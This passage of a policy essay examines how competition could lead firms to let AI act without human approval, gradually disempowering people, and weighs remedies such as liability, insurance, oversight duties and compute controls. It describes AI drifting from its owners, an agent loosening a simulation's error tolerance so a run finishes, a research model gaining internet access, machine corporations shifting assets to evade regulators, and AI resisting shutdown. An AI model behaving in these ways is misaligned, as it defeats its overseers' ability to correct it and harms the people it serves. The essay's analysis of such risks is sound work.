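In a July 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished work from the values that direct it. Parents who hire a guard for their children do none of the guarding, but the guard's work still serves what the parents care about. Carlsmith expects AI eventually to outperform people in almost every job, yet thinks human values could still direct the work. So even if AI made every decision in a market, that would not prove the fourth premise unless the owners' wishes also stopped having any effect.

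### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch tried to explain how that could happen with a central story about a "production web". Software companies sell management assistants that recommend more profitable decisions, and managers soon let the software direct their staff. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies negotiate fastest and increasingly trade materials, property, construction and utilities with one another. Eventually they can produce almost anything without outside help. They replace their remaining workers, who leave with generous retirement packages, and sell people plenty of cheap goods.

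People lose control while their lives seem to improve. Banks are too slow for the automated companies, which switch to digital currencies and leave auditors with little to examine. The courts can't help much, because competition law mainly covers harm to consumers, and prices are very low. Board members can no longer tell whether their own companies serve people or merely appease them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the companies are well defended and people cannot live without them. The companies then gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not.

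In another version, banks automate and governments demand regular reports on how each company's plans will benefit society. Some countries loosen these rules to attract business, their economies boom, and stricter countries either follow or lose importance. When citizens ask for a shutdown, governments find that they would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

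The story includes both parts of the fourth premise, that people lose control and that they can't regain it. But the companies' real objectives in the story are opaque networks of parameters, tuned for productive business during the early boom, so it is unclear whether the AI was ever obedient.

### What Critch and Christiano disagreed about

In the comments below the post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked why an aligned company would ever stop serving its shareholders. Such a company would also automate everything, trade with other automated companies and grow as fast as it could, but it would then give the proceeds to its owners. If its AI noticed that people were running short of food or air, it would put as much effort into securing those supplies as other companies put into building factories.

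Critch answered that no board would decide to abandon its shareholders. At first the board meets the automated chief executive regularly to correct its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act with fewer meetings. The AI may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to agree to stop together, and competition law makes it harder for them to try.

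Christiano did not accept that this AI was aligned. He considered it a standard example of what alignment research tries to prevent, because it keeps its owner content from day to day while moving further from what the owner wants. Others in the discussion added that aligned AI could help negotiate the missing agreement, since each system would predict where the race was heading and could report this to its board.

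Part of this dispute is about words. Christiano calls the drifting system misaligned, while Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and warns that small shortfalls multiply. If each of 10,000 successive decisions preserves 99.99 per cent of what the owner intended, only 37 per cent is left at the end. This calculation assumes that nobody corrects the errors along the way, and in Critch's scenario, the boards cancel the meetings meant for correcting them.

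The more important disagreement is about how much it costs a company to keep serving people. Christiano thinks the cost is tiny. He estimated that if an economy saves 99 per cent of its income and one person saves only 95 per cent, that person's share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If growth is proportional to saving, the loss is only about a third. Critch agreed that the long-run cost is small but worried about the early years, when a reckless group could make one country slightly faster than its rival. Each step might be too small to alarm a regulator, but the rival would copy it, and the steps would add up. In 2021 Critch put the chance that such a race would end in human extinction this century at 10 per cent or more, based on personal judgement rather than a model.

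In the replacement equation, how fast companies that keep their board meetings lose market share depends on how much the meetings slow their growth. Suppose these companies start with half the market, and the meetings reduce their annual growth rate by s. Their share falls to 1 per cent after 4.6/s years, which is 460 years if s is 0.01 and about nine years if s is 0.5.

Board meetings slow a company much less than the approvals in earlier examples. A board that spends eight days a year questioning its AI delays a few large decisions rather than thousands of small ones, and large decisions are usually worth reviewing. This supports Christiano's view for most of today's businesses. Critch's view would be better supported if rivals could redesign their products and renegotiate all their contracts between quarterly meetings.

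### Rivals who would agree and rivals who would not

Critch's boards all regret what they are doing, so they have a common interest in stopping. Carlsmith calls such competition negative-sum, because it leaves every participant worse off than some available alternative, as an arms race does. The remedy is an agreement, which may be hard to reach, but nobody wants the race for its own sake. Like the hunters in a stag hunt, the boards may need little more than confidence in one another, although some would still need a penalty to keep them from cheating.

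An agreement to limit a race won't restrain a rival that doesn't care what the race destroys. Carlsmith imagines two civilisations racing to settle distant galaxies, one to fill them with happy people and the other with paperclips. Both would rather not burn half a galaxy to arrive slightly sooner, so they can negotiate. But an agent that values expansion itself, which Carlsmith compares to a locust, would burn the galaxy for a small gain in speed and see no reason to stop.

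The freight owners resemble the civilisations that can negotiate, because they want money and an accident that ruined the industry would hurt them all. A program that spends all its income on copying itself is more like the locusts, and selection among AI systems might favour such programs. A person who welcomes the end of human control is also more like the locusts. An agreement among the other 99 per cent of actors would not bind this minority, so the majority would have to prevent it from growing.

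Carlsmith finds that remedy frightening too. Like Bostrom's singleton, an authority able to stop every such agent would be dangerous, and it could prevent people from ever trying anything new. He also doubts that a world of pure competition would be worthless, since its inhabitants would have to be highly intelligent and might be conscious. But he thinks such a world could be bad enough that people shouldn't simply let it happen.

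### Copying a rival while keeping supervision

If the strategy-stealing assumption holds, the majority could keep up with a reckless minority without restraining it. As Christiano (2019) stated it in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, a group of people should be able to win about as much "flexible" influence over the long-run future as an unaligned AI with similar resources. Flexible influence means resources and power that people can later use for whatever they turn out to want.

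The name comes from game theory. In the board game Hex, the second player cannot have a strategy that always wins, because the first player could adopt it and be one move ahead. By the same reasoning, if cautious people start with 99 per cent of the world's resources and equally capable AI, a reckless rival with 1 per cent should not be able to overtake them.

The cautious majority may still lose some influence because it wants to enjoy its wealth. Suppose a rival with 1 per cent of all wealth invests everything in future influence, while the majority invests a tenth of its 99 per cent. The majority then invests 9.9 times as much as the rival, so the rival's share of future influence is about 9 per cent instead of 1. Christiano regards this as a one-time loss that the majority might recover, for example by taxing savings.

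A cautious freight owner can copy the tenth firm's software, but if an advantage exists only because nobody reviews the AI, the owner would have to stop reviewing it to get the same advantage. An honest owner also won't copy an advantage that comes from fraud.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, raised a harder problem in reply to Christiano, which is that some strategies may be too complex or subtle for people to understand. An AI that defers to its user's short-term wishes will go along with the user's mistakes, and will do worse than one that overrides them. Suppose a freight firm's AI makes unusual proposals that earn $10,000 four times out of five and lose $20,000 otherwise. Each proposal earns $4,000 on average. A manager who blocks every proposal that people can't understand gives up that average gain each time, while a rival firm that lets its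 AI act without approval can earn it.

Christiano replied that the owner could give the AI a broad instruction, such as to make money and ensure that the owner remains in control of the company and its profits. The AI could then use strategies the owner cannot understand. This makes it easier for the owner to keep up, but nobody reviews the important steps any more, so the owner gives up supervision in the sense used here. Human control remains only if the AI really preserves the owner's power to stop it and take the business back, and the owner cannot confirm this by reviewing individual decisions they do not understand.

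So strategy-stealing gives cautious owners a fair chance of keeping their wealth, but a much smaller chance of keeping approval. Dai also suggested treating the assumption as something people could try to make true, rather than as a fact. For example, if AI developers found a reliable way to check whether a system would still obey a recall, owners could delegate far more without losing control.

### When institutions stop needing people

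Most people do not own a freight firm, so they would gain little if the owners kept control. They influence companies as workers and customers, and governments as voters, taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they need them. If AI does the work, institutions have one less reason to answer to people, even if no law changes.

Companies pay people because they need their labour, and people influence what companies produce by spending their wages. An automated company that sells mainly to other automated companies doesn't need workers or shoppers. Culture has depended on people to create and spread ideas, so ideas that ruined everyone who held them tended to die out. If AI systems wrote, recommended and summarised for one another, ideas could spread whether or not they were good for people.

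People have considerable power because the state needs them. Suppose a government raises 60 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages. A strike by half the workforce, measured by pay, would cost it 30 per cent of its revenue for as long as the strike lasted. If wages supplied only 4 per cent of revenue, the same strike would cost it 2 per cent. The government might also use AI to do the work of police officers and officials who could have refused its orders.

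Today these institutions can correct one another. Voters can regulate a company that mistreats its workers, and workers can strike against a government that ignores voters. Kulveit and colleagues worry that these checks could all weaken at once. Companies could use their wealth to influence politics, and AI-made culture could persuade people to welcome the change.

Losing economic importance makes people's political influence less secure, but it need not end it. Oil-rich countries provide a partial test of this. Some governments with large oil revenues collect little tax from their citizens and allow them little say. But Norway, which discovered its first major oil field in 1969, had strong democratic institutions before the oil money arrived, and it remained a democracy with high taxes. Pensioners also keep considerable political influence in many countries, although few of them work. They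 can vote, and they live among people whose work the state still needs.

Other critics accept much of this but expect a different outcome, because if people own and operate the AI systems, the profits still go to people. Rob Wiblin raised this point when he interviewed David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*. Duvenaud answered that ordinary competition leads to a race to the bottom even if everyone's personal AI is perfectly aligned with them.

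That answer works better for people who own little than for people who own a lot. A shareholder could ask an honest AI whether the company was drifting away from its owners, and vote to change course if it was. In an online discussion of the paper, one of its authors replied that chief executives and prime ministers already have less freedom than this assumes, because they often end up serving the institutions they lead. Many do, but they still tend to keep their salaries and a good deal of power. The evidence therefore makes it more plausible that a few owners could end up controlling most of the economy than that nobody would.

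In the discussion of *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, one participant objected that corrigible AI, which accepts correction from people, would solve this kind of problem. It would help, because an owner who noticed the drift could order the AI to change course. But an owner may not give that order if they expect it to lose them customers, and people who own no AI cannot give it.

Institutions could also drift away from what people want while people are still involved. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models in practice, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with autonomous systems. If such teams outperform people working alone, but their work reflects the users' values less and less, important work could drift in this way. Users may not object, because they gave favourable ratings to the conversations in which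 this kind of disempowerment occurred.

Jedlička doubts that society would be so passive. Drawing on the historian Alex Roland's work on weapons, he says that a technology creates options but people decide whether to take them. Their decision depends on what they expect as well as on what has already happened. If depositors believe a sound bank will fail, they withdraw their money and make it fail. In the same way, people who expect to lose their influence might organise against AI long before they lose it. They would have good reason to start early, since a strike or a tax revolt is most effective while the state still needs workers and taxpayers. But if most people thought the change was inevitable, they might not resist even while they could still win.

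### Why taking control back gets harder

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment. People must lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation, and they must have no realistic means of ever restoring it. Dependence alone is not enough, since cities depend completely on electricity but governments can still replace the company that runs the grid.

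The freight firms could struggle to restore manager approval because they have grown. Suppose each firm used to have ten managers who each approved 20 quotes a day, or 200 in total. With unsupervised AI, each firm now gives 2,000 quotes a day. Approving them all would take 100 managers per firm, or 1,000 across the ten firms, which never employed more than 100 between them. The firms would have to train the rest or turn away nine out of ten customers.

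If the 100 former managers are still available and each can train two others a year, who can then train others, the industry will have 300 managers after one year and 900 after two. It will reach 1,000 early in the third year. If it waits until only ten experienced managers are left, reaching 1,000 will take more than four years. But the owners could start with the largest tenth of all quotes, which takes only 100 managers, the number they had before, and might restore most of the control that matters.

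Meanwhile, other businesses adapt to the AI. Shops that can get a truck within the hour keep less stock, so a week without automated freight would leave their shelves empty. Ports and warehouses connect their software to the freight firms' AI and dismiss the people who used to answer the phone. A freight owner who wanted to switch off the AI would have had to phone a few customers in the first month, but might have to rebuild half the supply chain after ten years.

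People can also lose the skill they would need to take over from AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published evidence of this in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. They studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out possible growths during colonoscopies, which examine the bowel with a camera. In the three months before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients. In the three months after, the figure was 22.4 per cent for colonoscopies done without the AI. The doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

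A fall of about a fifth within months is striking, but the study covered only 1,443 examinations. It also did not assign doctors to the AI at random, so a difference in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. The study did not test whether the doctors' performance recovered after a few weeks without AI. If performance does recover that quickly, a hospital could reverse the loss quite easily.

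For AI agents, the evidence is less direct. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The better a machine works, the less practice its operator gets, yet the operator must take over in the rare and difficult cases where it fails. The paper reviews earlier research but does not measure any decline in skill.

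Oversight can fail even when people make an effort. In an experiment reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents that wrote code, some of it with defects that caused no visible error. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed such a defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they caught far more defects on some tasks than on others. The experiment measured performance at one moment, not a loss of skill, but it suggests that a company could put people back in charge of approval, see them working hard, and still not regain control.

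Mitchell and colleagues also describe how poor oversight could make itself worse. Developers often train AI on people's approval. Tired reviewers tend to approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, so the AI learns to produce more of them, and the next reviewers have even less reason to look closely. The paper presents this as a possible loop that could form without anyone intending it, and nobody has yet measured how strong it is.

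One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions, often too many and too fast for the user to follow. But they do not consider the loss of skill inevitable. Companies can have staff regularly do the work without AI, rotate staff between tasks, and plant errors to check whether reviewers still catch them.

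Airlines already train pilots to cope when automation fails. In 2009 the autopilot of an Air France jet disconnected over the Atlantic after ice blocked its speed sensors. The pilots lost control and all 228 people on board died. The American aviation regulator later urged airlines to give pilots more practice flying by hand, and pilots routinely rehearse emergencies in simulators. Regulators can require such training of every airline, but a freight firm that paid its managers to practise pricing loads without AI would bear an expense its competitors avoided.

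### When organisations have reversed course

Companies have withdrawn autonomy from AI several times. Klarna promised to hire people again, and McDonald's removed an automated order-taking system from more than 100 American drive-throughs in 2024. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia cancelled 45 job cuts it had announced after introducing an AI voice bot. The staff union had challenged the cuts, and the bank admitted that it had not considered all the relevant facts.

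These reversals were fairly easy because people with the right skills were still there. McDonald's had staff taking orders at thousands of other restaurants, and the Australian bank could keep employees it had planned to dismiss. The technology had also disappointed its users. These cases are good evidence against the second premise in those jobs, because they show that companies drop AI that works badly. They are much weaker evidence about whether a company would give up unsupervised AI that was making it money.

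OpenAI's pause is a better test, because the company stopped work it considered extremely valuable. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. When work resumed, the company ran frontier training without live internet access. It also has a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A leading company facing fierce competition could therefore still stop its most important project, fix a problem and start again.

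But the pause was short. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as Kinniment and colleagues found, a company that makes no progress for 11 days falls about 7 per cent behind a rival that keeps going. If the pause lasted a year, the rival's AI could complete tasks ten times as long. The pause also affected research rather than a service that hospitals or shops needed. So although it is strong evidence that a company can stop in an emergency, it is weak evidence that the company could stay stopped.

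### One firm and a whole economy

Restoring human approval can be easy for one freight firm but very hard for all of them at once. A single firm can hire managers from its competitors, and its customers can use another haulier while it reorganises. If all ten firms restore approval in the same week, they compete for the same few managers, and none has spare trucks to cover for the others.

A single firm that restores approval also puts itself at a competitive disadvantage, unless its customers value approval. Governments can remove this disadvantage by imposing the same rule on every firm within their borders, and they can do it quickly. In spring 2020 many governments closed shops, restaurants and offices within weeks to slow the spread of COVID-19, and British output fell by about a fifth in the second quarter of that year. Most people complied despite the losses. This counts against Critch's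 assumption that a government could not shut down a large part of the economy without fighting a civil war.

However, those governments kept food distribution, power stations and hospitals open, because people would have died without them. They could do so because enough people still knew how to run these services and could keep going to work. If unsupervised AI ran them and no people could, a government that ordered a general shutdown would have to exempt the systems it most needed to bring back under control. The government would first have to train people to take over, or build supervised systems that could. The unsupervised systems would have to keep running until then.

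## Removing the competitive advantage

Once a whole economy depends on AI that nobody reviews, restoring human approval could take years. Governments may find it easier to act while few firms let AI act without approval, by making sure those firms don't profit from it. If the tenth freight firm earned nothing extra by dropping human approval, it would not outgrow the other nine, and they would have no reason to copy it.

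### Making firms pay for their errors

In the earlier payoff model, a firm gains by dropping approval if it bears only 30 per cent of the damage from a $2,500 error, but not if it bears all the damage. If the alternative is having ten reviewers, the firm breaks even when it bears 40 per cent. Liability law can raise a firm's share above that level by making it compensate the people it harms.

A victim usually has to prove that a firm was negligent, meaning it took less than reasonable care. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. The difference matters more as unsupervised AI spreads, because judges consider what is normal in an industry when they decide what is reasonable. If eight freight firms let AI sign contracts that nobody reads, the ninth can argue that this is ordinary practice. A court may reject that defense, as an American appeals court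 did in 1932 when it held the owner of two tugs liable because they had no working radios, although few tug companies supplied them. Under strict liability, the firm could not use the defense.

Firms have also tried to blame the AI. In 2024 Air Canada in effect told a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was responsible for misinforming a customer about a refund, and the tribunal ordered the airline to pay the customer about C$800. California law has barred this defence since January 2026, as Markovic (2026) reports in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*. From 9 December 2026, European Union countries must also apply strict liability for defective products to software, including AI. But victims must still show a defect, and the rules cover harm to individuals, not a business's lost contracts.

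Liability is much weaker if victims don't notice the harm or can't afford to sue. Suppose only one in three victims of a $2,500 error wins compensation. The firm then pays $833 per error on average, and dropping approval becomes profitable again. Courts could correct this by awarding three times the loss. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed strict liability for advanced AI together with punitive damages, which exceed what the victim lost.

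Compensation also comes too late to prevent the first accident. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that loosens a simulation's error tolerance so that the run will finish. A court may punish the company afterwards, but only a control already in place can stop the agent. That control can be software instead of a person, and a firm will use software if it reduces errors more cheaply. Liability therefore discourages careless AI more than unsupervised AI.

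These rules work best on firms that have money and that victims can find. They have little effect on armies, because American law exempts combat from ordinary damages claims. They also have little effect on anyone who runs a program like the Automaton anonymously.

### Companies with too little to lose

The owners of a limited company can normally lose only what they put into it. In an earlier example, an AI earned $10 a task but caused $12.5 million of damage once in a million tasks, so each task did $12.50 of harm on average. A company with only $1 million can pay no more than that for the damage, so its expected liability is $1 a task. It makes an average profit of $9 a task on work that costs society more than it earns. Strict liability doesn't change this, because victims cannot collect money the company doesn't have.

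An AI-run freight broker could easily be such a company, since it can rent its computing power and needs no trucks of its own. Making the AI liable would not help. If a driverless car were a legal person, its manufacturer could argue that the car should pay damages. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) calls this "an empty formality" if the car owns nothing. Courts can make a company's owners pay, but usually only if the owners used the company for fraud or injustice.

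A different rule about proof would make it easier to hold the owner liable. Junhai Liu, a law professor in Beijing, discusses Chinese companies in which one person works with AI. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Liu on the Legal Status of AI-Empowered One-Person Companies* (2026), the sole shareholder has to prove that the company's assets are separate from their own. A creditor therefore doesn't have to untangle accounts that only the shareholder and the AI understand. But an owner who keeps the accounts separate can still leave the company with almost no assets.

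### Companies that copy themselves

Suppose an AI runs 1,000 companies with $5,000 each, and one of them causes $1 million of harm. Unless a court treats all the companies as one business, the victims can collect at most $5,000, and the other 999 companies keep their combined $4,995,000.

In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) call companies run only by AI "machine corporations" and warn that they could disempower people. Markovic summarises a scenario from the paper in which thousands of these companies register in the Marshall Islands and do business in America or Europe. When a regulator pursues one, the group files court challenges, moves assets to sister companies and creates new companies to hold them. Because no person is in charge, a court has no one to send to prison, so a machine corporation can break a rule whenever the expected profit exceeds the expected fine. *Human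 Indignity* (2018) described an earlier version of the problem, in which a company creates another that does something illegal and then ceases to exist.

Nobody has documented a group of AI-run companies doing this, but people already do something similar. In Australia, some directors strip a company of its assets, leave its debts unpaid and continue the business under a new name. The accounting firm PwC estimated that the practice cost the country between A$2.9 billion and A$5.1 billion in 2015–16. AI could make the same fraud faster and cheaper, and leave prosecutors without a director to charge.

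*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) argues that a government's power to dissolve any company it has created already amounts to an off-switch for AI-run companies. But dissolving a company doesn't shut down the program that runs it. If a court needs six months to dissolve a company and the program can register another every day, the program could have about 180 replacements by the time the case ends. Dissolution would work better if one order covered every company under common control, but only in countries that enforced such orders.

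In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose using AI-run companies to make liability an effective deterrent for AI. Each company would have identifiable human owners and its own assets, and could act only with a digital certificate linking the action to the company. An AI manager would need those assets, especially computing power, to pursue its goals, so the threat of damages would give it a reason to avoid causing harm. This is plausible if the company has a lot to lose and cannot move its assets to a copy, but the threat would do little to deter a company with only $5,000.

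### Insurance and capital

Compulsory insurance would turn the cost of a rare disaster into a regular expense. An insurer that covered the full $12.5 million would have to charge at least $12.50 a task. The firm in the example earns $10 a task, so it would lose money from the first day instead of making $10,000 a day until the accident. Its rivals would see the losses and have no reason to copy it.

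American law already requires most interstate trucking companies to carry at least $750,000 of liability insurance. That minimum has not changed since the 1980s, although prices have roughly tripled. The American nuclear industry has a stronger system, in which operators insure each site for $500 million and must contribute to a shared fund if an accident anywhere in the industry costs more. Each operator therefore has a financial interest in the others' safety, and since 1979 the industry has run its own inspection body. If freight firms had a similar fund, the others would have a reason to object when the tenth stopped reading its contracts.

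A capital requirement makes the firm hold the money itself. If investors want a return of 8 per cent, holding $12.5 million costs the firm $1 million a year, or about $2.70 a task, and the firm could lose the full $12.5 million in an accident. The rule would also burden small, careful firms, unless it applied only to firms that let AI act without approval. The regulator would have to apply the requirement to a corporate group as a whole. Otherwise, the group could split into companies that were each exempt.

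The main difficulty with insurance is that there have been too few accidents to estimate the risk. Many losses could also occur at once, because thousands of firms may use a model with the same fault. Since January 2026, the American company Verisk has offered insurers standard wording for excluding harm caused by generative AI from general business policies. A law requiring cover that no insurer would sell would amount to a ban. If insurers charged every firm the same price, firms would have less reason to be careful than they had without insurance, so premiums help to keep people in charge only if firms that supervise their AI pay less.

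### A duty to keep a person in charge

A government can also require human approval directly. Every firm in the market then has to pay for reviewers, so a cautious owner no longer loses customers to a domestic rival that has no reviewers.

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, contains the best-known duty of this kind. It requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can understand their limits, override their decisions and stop them. Organisations that use these systems must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Violators can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The duty was meant to apply from August 2026, but in May negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone it to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028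 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts.

The Act would apply to only some uses of AI in the freight market. It covers AI that chooses warehouse staff, but not AI that sets freight prices or signs contracts with hauliers. Even for hiring, it requires that a person be able to intervene, but not that they approve every decision. But for some uses of face recognition and similar technology, two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

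The greater danger is that human approval becomes a formality, as when Anthropic's testers let most dangerous commands through. The AI Act requires developers to make reviewers aware that people tend to trust machines too much, but this does not give reviewers more time. Courts can examine whether a person's approval was more than a formality. In a 2023 case about a German agency that calculated credit scores for banks, the EU's highest court ruled that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the bank relies on it heavily. A bank clerk's signature therefore does not necessarily make the decision human.

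Hoel and Aguirre want every company to have at least one identifiable person who really controls it and is responsible for what it does. This would make prison a possible punishment again, but they have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to fill that role in name only. Companies have long hired such stand-ins. In 2012 the *Guardian* and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists found 28 people who acted as directors of more than 21,500 companies, an average of almost 770 each. A full-time director with that many companies would have about two and a half hours a year for each.

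*Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating* (2026) proposes to treat a company as dormant if its chain of control leads to no accountable person. That would catch companies that no one controls, but not those that pay someone to pose as the accountable person. Investigators also need ownership records to follow the chain. Nearly two dozen US states have sued the Trump administration for scaling back the duty to report who owns a company, according to Law360's *AGs Sue To Block Treasury Rule Ending Shell Co. Reporting*.

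Regulators could test whether people actually review what they approve. Airports already insert pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images to check whether security staff notice them. A regulator could put ruinous contracts among those a freight manager has to approve, and fine the firm if the manager signs too many. It could also limit how many companies or decisions one person may be responsible for. These rules would make token approval more expensive, though foreign firms exempt from them would gain a larger advantage.

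### Taxes and licences

A tax on unsupervised operation could remove its competitive advantage without a ban. In the payoff model, if each error costs $500, a tax of just over $2 on each unsupervised task would make a firm that doesn't require approval earn slightly less than one with ten reviewers. Firms that gained much more from autonomy could still pay the tax and keep operating unsupervised.

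This is only a proposal, and a legislature would struggle to define what it was taxing. If a clerk clicks "approve" once for a batch of 1,000 quotes, the firm will call them supervised. If the tax applies to each contract, the AI can sign one for the whole year instead of 250 for single days. Computing power is easier to measure, but taxing it would also affect the nine firms that use AI under supervision. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term "fully autonomous" for AI that can develop its own objectives and lacks responsible human oversight. That definition would exclude the whole freight market, because even the tenth firm's AI pursues the objective its owner gave it.

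With a licence, the regulator doesn't need to put a price on each action. It could require a working off-switch, records and insurance, and withdraw permission as soon as something went wrong. California withdrew the robotaxi company Cruise's permission without waiting for an injured person to win a lawsuit. But an unlicensed AI that sends quotes by email is harder to spot than a driverless car, because it looks much like a human broker.

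Its owner may not need a special kind of company either. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites the legal scholar Shawn Bayern's argument that American company laws already let a company's members agree to give an algorithm's decisions legal effect. Rejecting Delaware's bill would therefore not prevent AI from running companies there. A licensing law would have to forbid unlicensed operation, and somebody would have to look for violations.

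### Making review cheaper

Asking firms to keep people in charge works only if their owners are willing to give up some profit. Cheaper review also reduces what the tenth owner would gain by refusing. In the payoff model, if review costs $2 a task instead of $4, dropping approval is profitable only when an error costs less than $500, rather than $1,000.

A firm can save even more by reviewing only the tasks that matter most. Suppose software picks out a tenth of the tasks, and these contain 80 per cent of the serious errors. One reviewer can check all of them, at a cost of $400 a day for 1,000 tasks. If the reviewer catches four out of five errors, as in the original model, the firm prevents 64 per cent of all serious errors.

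| Profit per day for 1,000 tasks | Error costs $500 | Error costs $1,000 | Error costs $2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $7,500 | $5,000 | −$2,500 |
| Review of every task at $4 | $5,500 | $5,000 | $3,500 |
| Review of every task at $2 | $7,500 | $7,000 | $5,500 |
| Review of the riskiest tenth at $4 | $8,700 | $7,800 | $5,100 |

Selective review is more profitable than no review whenever an error costs more than $125, so an owner could choose it for profit alone.

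Hospitals have shown that AI can reduce the work of oversight while doctors still make the decisions. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, led by the radiologist Kristina Lång, AI scored each breast scan for risk. Two radiologists read the riskiest scans and usually one read the others. According to the results, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025, radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings and found 29 per cent more cancers than when two read every scan. The hospitals were not competing with rivals that had dropped the doctors, however, so the trial does not show that the arrangement would last in a competitive market.

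Selective review depends on the software that chooses what people see. In the example, it leaves one serious error a day among 900 unchecked tasks. A manager who also checked 20 of these tasks at random each day would find such an error only about once every 45 days. If the software failed and chose tasks at random, the manager would find one about every ten days with the same number of checks. Random checks can therefore reveal a large failure fairly soon, but they stop very few individual errors.

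Better software may also replace the human reviewers it was meant to help, as automated checks have begun to do in programming. Cheaper oversight keeps people involved only where they add something the software lacks, or where customers or the law require them.

When customers choose the fastest firm, speeding up review may achieve nothing. If the nine cautious freight firms cut their reply time from half a day to two hours, they still lose every customer who accepts the first quote, because the tenth firm replies in one minute. A manager could decide in 30 seconds, but that would hardly be a review. Customers could solve the problem by collecting quotes until five o'clock and then choosing the best, just as batch auctions would reduce the reward for speed in financial markets. One large shipper could do this alone, but it would have to give up instant booking.

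### Rights for AI systems

By contrast, Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving highly capable AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They are worried about systems whose goals conflict with people's. A company has a strong reason to switch such an AI off or reprogram it, so the AI has a reason to resist, and each side may want to strike first.

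In their model, each side gets 3,000 if both leave each other alone and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Attacking is better whatever the other side does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. A contract not to attack would not help, because the winner could destroy the courts that would enforce it. But courts can enforce small bargains, such as computing power in exchange for a new vaccine. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth more than a successful surprise attack, so peace becomes the better choice for an AI that expects to keep trading.

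People could still sell their work even if AI were better at everything. Suppose an hour of an AI's computing power is worth $1,000 in research, and maintaining its servers would take it an hour. The AI gains by paying a person less than $1,000 to do the job, even if the person takes all day. But people need food and energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that if energy were scarce, keeping people alive could cost the AI more than their work was worth.

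They also accept that rights could help a moderately powerful AI grow rich and strong enough to defeat people with little loss to itself, at which point it would have no reason to trade. They still expect rights to reduce the danger overall, because in their model a moderately powerful AI without rights is practically certain to attack. Much of the argument depends on that assumption. If the AI would otherwise have obeyed its owner, as in the freight market, giving it property creates a new independent competitor.

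Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, objects that rights are freedom from control, so granting them to AI means losing control of it. An AI that runs a company also gets the company's right to spend money on elections, and could use it to seek further rights. Salib and Goldstein would grant an AI rights only on the condition that it not use its wealth to increase its ability to harm people. Courts would then have to distinguish spending that violates this condition from ordinary investment, and the same computing power can serve both purposes.

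These rights would affect the cascade mainly by increasing what an independent AI can earn. An AI freight broker with these rights could sign contracts that customers trust, buy trucks and reinvest all its profits, so it could grow faster than the Automaton, which depends on its creator and suppliers. An owner who had to pay an AI for its work would gain less from using it, but the nine cautious firms might have to pay too, which would leave their disadvantage unchanged. The rights would probably speed up the spread of unsupervised AI, even if they made violence less likely. They would also make that spread harder to reverse, because people could no longer take back trucks that legally belonged to the AI.

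## Limiting what unsupervised AI systems can obtain

Liability, taxes and licences do little to restrain somebody who runs AI anonymously or wants people to lose control. But an AI system that grows by itself needs a capable model, computing power, money, an identity that others will deal with, and people or machines to act for it in the physical world. Suppliers could keep the system small, whatever its creator wanted, by refusing to provide some of these.

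Most of these controls would barely affect the tenth freight firm, which is a registered company with a bank account and pays its cloud bills. A supplier that checks the firm's identity learns who owns it, but not whether anyone reads its contracts. The controls work best against programs with no responsible owner, such as a copy of the Automaton whose creator has disappeared. For the controls to affect ordinary firms, suppliers would also have to ask how customers supervise their AI.

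### Computing power

Computing power has the most concentrated supply. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the machines that print their finest details. Most users rent computing power instead of buying chips. In 2025 Amazon, Microsoft and Google received a little over 60 per cent of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure, according to Synergy Research Group.

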